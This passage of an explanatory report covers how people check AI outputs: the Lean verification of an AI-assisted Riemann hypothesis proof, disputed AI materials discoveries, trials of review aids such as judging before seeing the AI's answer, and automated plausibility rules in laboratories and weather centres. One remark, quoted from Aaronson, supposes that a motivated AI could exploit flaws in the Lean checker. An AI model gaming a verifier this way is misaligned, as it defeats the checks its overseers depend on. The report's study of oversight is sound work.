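| 4. Conflicts with a known impossibility | Structural prior | No known conflict, though nobody could search the code in ten minutes | No |
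| 5. Retreats into vague wording | Structural prior | Alpöge warns that parts of his timeline "might make zero sense" | Perhaps |
| 6. No new idea | Base rate | A new way to adapt an old method | No |
| 7. Ignores earlier work | Base rate | The argument descends from one by Stepanov | No |
| 8. Wastes space on standard material | Surface cue | Millions of unnecessary lines | Yes |
| 9. Dwells on deep implications | Surface cue | "One dawn across science of something far greater" | Yes |
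| 10. Techniques too weak | Structural prior | Much of modern number theory | No |

All three surface cues would have counted against a correct proof, Sign 8 most strongly. Alpöge wrote that Claude had produced a version in ordinary mathematical language, more than 250,000 pages long, whose first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to prove the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, so more than 99% of the original code was unnecessary.

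It is doubtful that Sign 5 applies, because Alpöge was vague about the explanation but not the proof. He admitted that Claude knew parts of the mathematics better than he did and that he was paraphrasing its summary. But he said the code proved everything without extra assumptions, and anyone with a large enough computer could test that claim.

The signs in the proof's favor were weaker evidence than the table suggests. For signs 6, 7 and 10, a reader had to rely mostly on Alpöge's note. It explains that Stepanov had solved a simpler version of the problem with a method that uses repeated zeros, which are hard to imitate with whole numbers. Claude proposed to imitate them with a very long chain of "theta lifts", a tool from another part of number theory. An expert could see that this idea was new and addressed a real obstacle. But an AI system could also write a note like that about a proof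 that fails.

Another of Aaronson's 2010 signs was more informative. He asked whether a claimed proof comes with weaker results, since nobody should expect to reach step 40 without passing steps 1, 2 and 3. In this case AI had already produced some. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a failed August attempt on the hypothesis that still improved a bound on how many of the zeros lie on the line. In October OpenAI proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. Those results were a reason to take the November claim seriously, although other people had obtained the October one with a different company's model.

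On the same day, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a more conventional claim, a draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, which he described as "all human, with no AI". Vakil wrote that Brian Conrad, a mathematician whose judgment he trusted, had studied it for months and that it was "so far looking good". A reader who judged the two claims by their presentation would have preferred this one. However, Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that about eight hours after posting the 940-page draft, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

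### What settled the matter

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and from results it has already checked, but the theorem proved may not be the one intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be more dangerous. If the programmer accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

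Buzzard recommends checking four things: whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians mean, whether all of the code compiles in Lean, whether it proves that statement and not an altered one, and whether the proof avoids exploiting a bug in Lean itself. The day after the announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reported that the proof passed all four checks.

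The statement was the easiest part to check because Loeffler and Stoll had already written a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

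Others then compiled the code and looked for hidden assumptions, since someone could, for instance, "prove" the hypothesis by adding it to the axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran nanoda, a separately written checker, which found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems depend on.

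A separately written checker can catch false proofs that Lean accepts because of bugs in its own program. Such bugs have let people prove that 0 = 1. The checker would not help if Lean's underlying logic were at fault, since both programs use that logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore also used two checkers that come with a proof, based on ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false result.

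Earlier claims show why it would not have been enough for the code to compile. In the Zulip Chat Archive, which stores Lean users' discussions, someone who had announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis concedes that the first version was more like a sketch, then offers a new one that "compiles cleanly" and describes its main result as a biconditional. Such a result shows only that the hypothesis is true if and only if some other statement is, and that statement still has to be proved. Altered theorem statements and added axioms come up in another discussion in the archive as typical faults of such claims.

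Aaronson bet on the proof before these checks were complete. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), he warned that a motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws, but he saw no sign of that. He also noted that people had retracted several AI results without a Lean certificate, but none yet with one. He therefore relied on the rate of retractions among AI proofs that Lean had accepted, which was a new category.

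Lean's record was encouraging but short. Buzzard counted 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, of which about 45% had some Lean code. OpenAI had retracted three, none of which had any. If Lean made no difference, there would still be about a 17% chance that all three retracted papers had no code. All three were also retracted over a sign error, so they may amount to a single mistake. The better reason to trust Lean is that it checks every step of a proof.

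A reader who began with the skeptical estimate of 5% should also have accepted the result. If a true claim is 1,000 times as likely as a false one to pass all four of Buzzard's tests, passing them raises the odds that the result is true from 1:19 to 1,000:19, a probability of about 98%. The real ratio is probably higher than 1,000, since several teams repeated the tests with different programs.

Many other results lack such thorough checks. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 October results with Lean code, the code did not even include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but readers could easily assume so if they knew only that a paper came with Lean code. Long definitions are also hard to check. When the company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the statement it proved depended on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions,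 and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it.

A computer check also does not explain the proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible, so that mathematicians can check it themselves instead of taking anyone's word for it. People who accept the Riemann proof do rely on software they did not write, but anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks, while most readers could not check a 940-page paper. Understanding the proof is a separate aim, which mathematicians have only begun to pursue. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, itself written with AI, still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove, and for those the reader has to turn to the code.

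### New materials and disordered crystals

Chemists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. To test a computer's prediction that a compound is stable, somebody has to make the compound and work out what they made. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. At the same time, a Berkeley team led by Gerbrand Ceder reported that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

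The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined samples of GNoME's list of predicted materials in 2024. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many on the list were known compounds with one element swapped for a similar one. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, so a chemist can tell from the formula alone that they are unlikely to be useful in practice. Cheetham and Seshadri accepted that the method gave credible compositions overall, so they were mainly disputing whether predicted stability is enough to call a compound a new material.

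Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues raised a more serious objection to the A-Lab in 2024. They examined its products one by one and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. For about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the A-Lab had probably made a known compound with a disordered structure, which the software had misidentified as a new, ordered one.

Their argument relies on a prior expectation about how atoms arrange themselves. The prediction software gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but ions of similar size and charge, such as magnesium and nickel in an oxide, often share positions at random. Heat favors this mixing because disorder lowers the free energy, by up to *kT* ln 2 per position if two elements share the positions equally, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C that is about 0.08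 electronvolts. If a calculation that ignores temperature puts the ordered structure's energy lower by less than that, as it easily can, the furnace will produce the disordered structure.

Chemists can use X-rays to tell an ordered arrangement from a disordered one, because the ordered one usually produces extra peaks in the X-ray pattern. The A-Lab's software analyzed its patterns automatically, and Leeman and colleagues judged that such analysis was not yet reliable. The rule about similar ions is only a warning sign, since some similar ions do order themselves. Someone who knows what to look for can settle the case by examining the X-ray data.

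Google DeepMind stood by its paper, saying that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the compounds it predicted. Ceder accepted that a human could analyze the X-ray data better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Hundreds of confirmed compounds show that GNoME's predictions are often sound, but they are a tiny share of the 380,000 predicted. A laboratory that can make specified compounds is useful even if it cannot determine whether they are new.

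In January 2025 Microsoft published MatterGen, a program that designs materials with requested properties, and reported making one of its designs. Later that year, the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the product was a disordered compound already described in 1972 and included in the program's training data. Other researchers have trained software to predict which compounds will be disordered, so that reviewers can flag them before anyone tries to make them. For drug design, chemists have built PoseBusters, which tests whether predicted molecular structures are physically possible.

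### Which checks have lasted

Surface cues were the first of these checks to become unreliable, because the quality of an AI system's writing may not match the quality of its mathematics. Structural priors have lasted longer because they concern the result and not its author. An argument that would prove 2SAT hard is wrong whether a person or an AI wrote it, and magnesium and nickel mix in a furnace even if a person or an AI predicted otherwise. Structural priors can become unreliable too, because some, such as Sign 10, depend on a reader's sense of what a technique can do, and an AI may find a use for the technique that nobody had imagined.

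Estimates of how likely different sources are to solve hard problems need regular updating. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought OpenAI's October result on the zeta function was "complete science fiction". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and released results on 372. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer call normal for new mathematics. Even counting the repaired proofs as failures, more than 95% had held up by then. In 2011, the Experimental Mathematics blog had suggested a rate of 5% at best for unlikely sources.

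The two figures describe different classes, so the new one should not simply replace the old. OpenAI selected what to release and left out more than nine-tenths of the problems. Few people had read the proofs closely after four days, so some errors may have remained. The new figure is also a poor guide to proofs that strangers write with a public AI model and send in. A stranger is now more likely to have a correct proof than in 2011, but can also produce many more wrong ones that look equally good. A reviewer can avoid guessing how often such proofs are correct by asking for Lean code and a short statement of the theorem that an expert can read.

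## Trials of aids that make reviewers' checks explicit

Most outputs don't come with anything like a Lean proof. For those outputs, an organization can try to improve the reviewer's check by changing when the reviewer makes it, what they see and who else takes part. Researchers have tested several such aids, and the results have been less encouraging than the reasoning behind the aids would suggest.

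### Judging before seeing the output

Reviewers who see an output before making their own judgment may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Many workplaces still show the output first. Prison officials in Catalonia, for example, see a program's estimate of an inmate's risk of reoffending and click a button to confirm or modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagreed with the program only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classed as high-risk reoffended.

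Agudo and colleagues imitated this procedure with 150 people from Spain. In each of three cases, participants read witness statements about a crime and rated the probability of the defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave its own rating, which contradicted the statements in the last case. Of the people who had not yet seen the AI's rating, 66% judged that case correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. The people who judged first then had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, and only 43% of them gave the correct answer at that point, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step. That difference could be due to chance. Of the 150 participants, 25 adopted the AI's wrong rating outright, and nearly half chose "medium", a compromise between the AI and the witnesses.

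Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared the two orders with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The physicians named the disease in photographs of a wide range of skin conditions. Everyone judged 12 photographs twice. Some answered alone and then with the AI's suggestion, while others answered with the suggestion and then reconsidered with it hidden. The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of the second answers. The two groups of lay people were half a percentage point apart, and the two groups of physicians were two points apart, with a margin of error of about seven.

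The order may still have affected how much people relied on the AI. In their August 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, Xu, Hu and colleagues called participants deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who also read a language model's explanation, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's output came first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on their thinking for themselves first.

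The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The 19-point difference was the largest among four ways of presenting the AI's prediction, and each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions. Without help, physicians' top diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. If the cases that the AI got wrong were about as hard as the others, roughly three-quarters of physicians would have misdiagnosed every one they saw even without the AI.

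Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering, and 85% when they consulted it first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points.

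Judging first also caused an unexpected problem in that trial, because physicians gave the AI their answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats the physician's ideas no longer provides an independent check, so physicians who judge first should not show it their answers.

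Other experiments have had mixed results on whether judging first helps when the AI is wrong. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. People who answered before seeing wrong AI advice did better than those who saw the advice first. But in the heart-sound experiment, participants who judged first did worse on the last ten recordings.

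One possible reason is what the researchers told people about the AI. Schlicker and colleagues gave participants the 96% accuracy figure, while Dong and colleagues warned the experts who rated teaching videos that the AI could be wrong. Those experts also rated the videos before seeing the AI's output. They seldom revised a rating after seeing a planted error, and only 17% of the revisions followed the error.

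### Letting a second person break ties

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer forms an independent answer, but it is of little use if the reviewer then abandons it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme that prevents this. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides the case.

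Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right. For a yes-or-no question on which everyone's mistakes are independent,

accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The person and the AI are both right in a share *ha* of cases. The rest of the formula covers disagreements, which are resolved correctly only if the second person is right.

Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. In 1,000 cases, the person and the AI are both right in 720, both wrong in 20 and disagree in 260. The second person settles 208 of those disagreements correctly, which makes the scheme 92.8% accurate, better than either the person or the AI alone.

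If the AI advises the person instead, the result depends on how people respond to disagreement. In the data that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people switched to the AI's correct answer 34% of the time when their first answer was wrong, and kept a correct first answer 80% of the time when the AI disagreed. At those rates, people in the example would adopt the AI's answer in 61 of the 180 cases where only the AI was right and keep their own in 64 of the 80 where only they were right. They would get 845 answers correct, fewer than the AI's 900.

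The table applies the same formulas and rates to other levels of accuracy.

| Each person alone | AI alone | Person with AI advice | Second person breaks ties | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 85% | 93% | 26% |
| 80% | 99% | 87% | 96% | 21% |
| 51% | 87% | 64% | 69% | 49% |

The scheme beats advice whenever the second person would settle more disagreements correctly than a person with advice does. It does not always beat the AI alone. It overrules the AI only when two people have independently contradicted it. If each person is right 80% of the time, the two are 16 times as likely to both be right as to both be wrong, so overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the AI is less than about 94% accurate (odds of 16 to 1). An AI that is 99% accurate is usually right even when both people disagree with it.

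The last row resembles a real task in the data, spotting fake hotel reviews, where people did little better than guessing. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than the scheme in three of 16 comparisons, and all three came from this task.

Berger and colleagues tested the scheme on more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer, detection of deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. It was more accurate than advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. However, the researchers combined answers that people had already given alone, so nobody actually worked under the scheme. A second person who knows they see only disputed cases might judge them differently.

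The scheme also caught fewer errors than people with advice did. Its final answer was correct 10.4 percentage points more often when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. People tend to struggle with the same cases as the AI, so the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so per 100 cases the scheme avoided about eight false rejections and let through about three more errors. If a missed error does more than about three times the harm of a false rejection, advice would have been better.

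The choice of the second person greatly affects accuracy. When the first person was among the least accurate, a highly accurate second person made the final answers 17 points more accurate than AI advice would have. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and bring in its best diagnosticians only for the disagreements.

### Using AI to help the reviewer

An AI can also suggest answers to the reviewer or divide a question into parts. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI was lying or whether a robot's plan was unsafe. They counted the most common answer among three people as the human answer to each question. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the AI model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the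 questions people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so anyone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

Some participants chose among up to three answers that Sonnet suggested, each with a short reason. For others, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's breakdown. But participants' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong. These losses were roughly offset by gains on questions that the models got right, of 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.

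The losses matter most when a reviewer's job is to stop something harmful. In one set of robot tasks, people recognized 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's parts, although with help they became better at recognizing safe plans.

The aids gave people less to check than their designers had hoped. Shi and colleagues offered several answers in random order so that people would consider alternatives to the model's top answer. In a test of spotting lies, when the top answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly approved its answers.

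Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random, so differences between the participants may explain some of the results. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when the researchers measured their accuracy but not when participants used them, so participants did not always see the answers that the researchers had scored.

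Confidence did not show whether to believe the human or the AI, either. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets and methods for choosing between the human and the AI answer. Even the best-performing rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the more accurate of the two. Human errors overlapped less with a model's errors (a correlation of 0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60). A person is therefore a better independent check on a model than another model is, provided the person has not seen the first model's answer.

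Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested similar help on 191 questions about which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The help made people better at accepting good suggestions, raising accuracy by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right. There is little sign that it helped people catch bad suggestions, since the 5.3-point rise where the model's suggestions were wrong could be chance.

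Splitting questions into parts raised accuracy by 25 points in a test of reading long texts, but had no effect in three tests of detecting deception. The parts seem to have covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. A written checklist could fail in the same way if an output passes every item but the list leaves out the check that matters.

Aids that direct reviewers to the evidence look more promising. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court files met the requirements for a judgment against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant that cited passages in the files made them 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25% faster. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier fact-checking work in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found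 but not its verdict. Seeing the evidence lets reviewers check a claim themselves instead of only agreeing or disagreeing with a suggested answer.

Showing people an argument for each possible answer may also help when the AI is wrong. In one study by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), it made people more accurate in those cases but gave no overall advantage.

### Explanations

An explanation that gives bad reasons should expose an error, but only if the reviewer recognizes that the reasons are bad. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to identify professions from short biographies. All of them saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. The highlights made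 people less likely to accept wrong predictions for easy biographies. This benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder, and for the hardest ones the highlights may have made people more likely to accept an error.

If an AI labels a surgeon as a professor and highlights the word "university", a reader who has noticed that she operates on patients will see that the AI gave too much weight to where she works, but a reader who is unsure may take the highlighted word as a reason to agree.

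Fluent explanations can be even more persuasive. In the study of skin photographs, a bare prediction raised lay people's accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. With a language model's explanation, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1. In one case the AI mistook a mole for melanoma, and the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are also asymmetrical, and lay people could not judge how much the asymmetry mattered.

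These explanations still raised average accuracy, because the AI was right about ten of the 12 photographs. If the explanations had the same effects at other levels of AI accuracy, they would give better overall results than predictions alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, but they would also make each of its errors harder to catch.

Wrong suggestions barely affected the physicians, with or without explanations. Columbia DBMI describes their expertise as a firewall, but the physicians were so rarely right without help that they had few correct answers to lose. Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, warns that the people who could benefit most from AI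 are often the most likely to be misled. Lay people who always deferred to the AI had been right 65.8% of the time without it, compared with 72.5% for the other lay people.

### Checklists, double-checks and base rates

None of these trials tested a cross-check of take-off data, a second nurse's calculation of a dose, a written checklist or a note giving the relevant base rate. The evidence for these aids therefore comes from accidents, arithmetic and experiments designed for other purposes.

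The Melbourne crew skipped one required comparison and missed the mismatch in another, so a written procedure does not ensure that people check properly. When both numbers are already in computers, software could compare them more reliably than a busy pilot can.

A double-check helps most when the two people work separately. Suppose each of two nurses catches 70% of wrong doses and questions 5% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 91% of the wrong doses and question almost 10% of the correct ones. If seeing the first nurse's calculation makes the second nurse catch only half as many of the remaining errors, together they catch 80.5% of the wrong doses.

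The only evidence that base rates help is indirect. It comes from the forecasting course, which taught them along with other skills. An outdated error rate can mislead reviewers, so a note that gives an error rate should also say when it was measured and on which version of the system.

### A worked review sheet

Suppose an AI drafts a company's monthly report and states that customer complaints fell from 500 to 200. The sheet below shows what a reviewer might write. A step is "tested" if at least one of the studies above compared results with and without it, and "untested" otherwise. None of these studies tested the whole sheet.

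| Step | Example entry | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the output, write down your own estimate | "450 to 550 complaints" | Helped first judgments in the study by Agudo and colleagues, but final answers improved little or not at all in most trials | Tested, mixed results |
| Write down how much such figures usually vary | "Never more than 15% in a month" | A forecasting course that included base rates improved accuracy | Untested alone |
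| Compare numbers that should agree | "The text says 60%, and 500 to 200 is 60%" | The Melbourne crew missed a mismatch | Untested |
| Ask what changed in how the figure was produced | "New complaints form on the 1st" | Reasoning about base rates only | Untested |
| Open the evidence that the AI cites | "The data covers the web form but not phone calls" | Court-file reviewers became faster and more accurate with citations | Tested, helped |
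| Ignore any explanation that you cannot judge | "It credits better staff training, which I can't confirm" | Zhang and colleagues found that explanations helped only with easy decisions | Explanations tested, this rule untested |
| If you still disagree, ask someone who has seen neither answer | "Asked Priya whether complaints fell by half. She says no" | More accurate than advice in the analysis by Berger and colleagues, but caught fewer errors | Tested on past decisions |
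| Record the disagreement and the fact behind your decision | "Rejected because phone complaints are missing" | Few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that the AI was getting worse | Untested |

The sheet takes several minutes, so a reviewer with hundreds of outputs could use it only for those that a quick check has flagged and for a random sample of the rest.

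## Plausibility rules built into software

A reviewer has time to fill in a review sheet for only a few outputs a day, but a program can apply the same rule to every output. However, the program applies only the rules that someone has written. It can flag 39 tablets only if a limit has been set in advance, whereas a nurse may notice that 39 is a lot without ever having thought about a limit.

### From expert checks to code

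Suppose a water company uses software to read photographs of household meters. Programmers could turn the experts' checks into five rules, as in this simplified code:

```
flags = empty list
if used < 0 or used > 200:               add "range" to flags
if used > 3 * used_last_month:           add "change" to flags
if used != reading - last_reading:       add "consistency" to flags
if reading differs from customer's
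   own reading by more than 5:           add "second source" to flags

if flags is empty:  send the bill
else:               keep the reading, log the flags, ask a person

once a day:
if more than 4% of homes used no water:  look for a common cause
```

The first rule is a magnitude check. Its lower limit is physical, because a home cannot use a negative amount of water, but its upper limit of 200 cubic meters is customary, and a family that fills a large swimming pool might exceed it. The second rule compares the home with its own past, so it can catch a reading that would be normal for a bigger household. The third can be applied without any knowledge of water use. The fourth uses the customer's reading as an independent source, provided that the customer did not copy it from the last bill.

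The daily rule tests many outputs together. A single reading of zero is plausible because the residents may be on holiday. If 2% of water readings are normally zero and the share rises to 10%, the software has probably started to misread some meters.

Other expert checks are harder to code. A bank employee knows that thieves don't pay their victims' electricity bills, but a programmer would have to anticipate that case and every similar one.

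### Blood tests that change too much

Clinical laboratories use rate-of-change rules called *delta checks*, which compare a patient's result with their previous one. A large change may mean that someone mislabeled a tube or that fluid from a drip diluted the blood, but it may also mean that the patient got worse.

Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021) calculated the percentage change between consecutive results at a Barcelona hospital in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*. They set limits that the largest 5% of rises and the largest 5% of falls would exceed. For potassium, the limits were a fall of 19% and a rise of 22%. For sodium, which the body controls tightly, the limit was 4% in either direction. They then applied the limits to 43 reports that laboratory staff had found to be wrong. The table shows the five most useful tests.

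| Test | Drip contamination caught | Mislabeled samples caught |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 21 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
| Albumin | 9 of 18 | 5 of 5 |
| Creatinine | 15 of 31 | 10 of 12 |
| Glucose | 21 of 31 | 3 of 12 |
| Hemoglobin | 17 of 30 | 6 of 12 |

The glucose test detected contamination well, probably because many IV drips contain sugar, but it missed most mislabeled samples. No single test caught more than 64% of all the errors, and the weakest caught 12%. The five tests in the table together caught all 43 errors.

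That perfect score probably overstates the share of errors the rules catch, because the sample included only errors that staff had already noticed during their ordinary checks. The rules also need an earlier result, which existed for only about half to two-thirds of the measurements.

Combining rules also increases the number of false flags. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro set each limit to flag 10% of results, partly based on how many results staff had time to review. If five such limits were independent, 41% of correct samples would exceed at least one. The real figure would be lower if the results tend to rise and fall together.

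Laboratories find no error behind most delta-check flags. *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) covers 4,505 flagged cases from 49 laboratories. Staff traced about 5% of them to a problem with the sample or the test, such as a clot, and only 12 (0.3%) to a mislabeled sample. They released 56% of the results unchanged and without comment. Some of those may have been wrong, since laboratories did not investigate every flag.

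How often a flag revealed a testing problem depended on the test. It happened with 12 of 46 flags for a measure of hemoglobin concentration inside red blood cells, but only 13 of 457 for urea nitrogen, which changes with diet, fluids and kidney function. A laboratory could therefore save work by dropping the rules whose flags least often reveal problems. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, from Croatia, advises using delta checks only for tests that doctors order often and that vary little within one person.

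Machine learning can combine test results better than separate limits for each test can. *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021) compared laboratory staff with programs on simulated sample mix-ups, using electrolytes, urea and creatinine. Staff judged 77.8% of cases correctly, a simple decision tree 86.5% and a neural network 92.1%. The staff had only the numbers, whereas at work they could have called the ward. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* describes another comparison, in which a program spotted mismatched results better than seven of 11 laboratory experts and no worse than the other four.

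Even an accurate program can raise mostly false flags, because mix-ups are rare. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, report this problem in a study of children's blood counts. In a simulation with few mix-ups, the share of flags that were correct ranged from 1% to 75%, depending on how suspicious a result had to be before the program flagged it.

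Errors that look like ordinary illness are the most likely to get past such rules. Blood diluted with IV fluid has a low hemoglobin level, as does the blood of many hospital patients. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* used machine learning to search old records and estimated that about 2% of inpatients' sets of three blood counts included a contaminated one. It also identified 2,376 transfusions in 2024 that followed a contaminated count and may have been unnecessary. The missed errors appear to have affected treatment, although both figures are estimates by a program trained on simulated contamination, and doctors have other reasons to give blood.

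### Weather observations that contradict the forecast

Weather centers receive millions of measurements, and a few are badly wrong because an instrument has failed or someone has swapped two digits. In 1988 Andrew Lorenc and O. Hammon published a method that estimates the probability that an observation contains such a *gross error*. *Atmospheric Data Quality Control and Its Impact on Data Assimilation* (Lorenc, 2009) explains how the Met Office, Britain's weather service, applied it.

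The program starts with the past error rate for that type of observation. It then compares the observation with a short-range forecast for the same place and time. The method assumes that correct observations cluster around the forecast in a bell curve, while gross errors are spread evenly over the plausible range. By Bayes' rule,

P(gross error | observation) = *gk* / (*gk* + (1 − *g*)*N*)

Here *g* is the past rate of gross errors, *k* is the density of gross errors at any value in the range, and *N* is the height of the bell curve at the observed value. The program next compares the observation with nearby ones and adjusts the probability again. It rejects the observation if the probability is then above 50%.

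For example, suppose 3% of pressure readings are gross errors, spread evenly over a range of 50 hectopascals (hPa), so that *k* is 0.02. Correct readings typically differ from the forecast by about 1 hPa (the standard deviation) in calm weather and about 2 hPa near a storm, where forecasts are less accurate. The table gives the probability of a gross error before the program looks at neighboring stations.

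| Difference from the forecast | Calm weather | Near a storm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hPa | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 hPa | 12% | 1% |
| 4 hPa | 82% | 2% |
| 6.5 hPa | Over 99.99% | 38% |

A program that uses the calm-weather figures in all conditions will reject correct readings in storms, when forecasters need them most. Lorenc warns of this and recommends estimating the forecast's uncertainty separately for each situation. Checking neighboring stations can also prevent a correct reading from being rejected. If a neighbor reports a similar drop, and this is 20 times as likely when the first reading is correct as when it is wrong, the probability that the first reading is wrong falls from 82% to 19%. But a faulty neighboring station can make a correct reading look wrong.

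A storm that struck France in December 1999 shows how a plausibility rule could reject a correct reading. According to a slide from ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, its model put the surface pressure at 970 hPa, while observations showed 963.5 hPa and neighboring stations supported them. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014) explain in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* that ECMWF's usual limits would reject a pressure reading about 4 hPa away from the forecast, though the forecast can be wrong by more than that near the middle of a deep cyclone.

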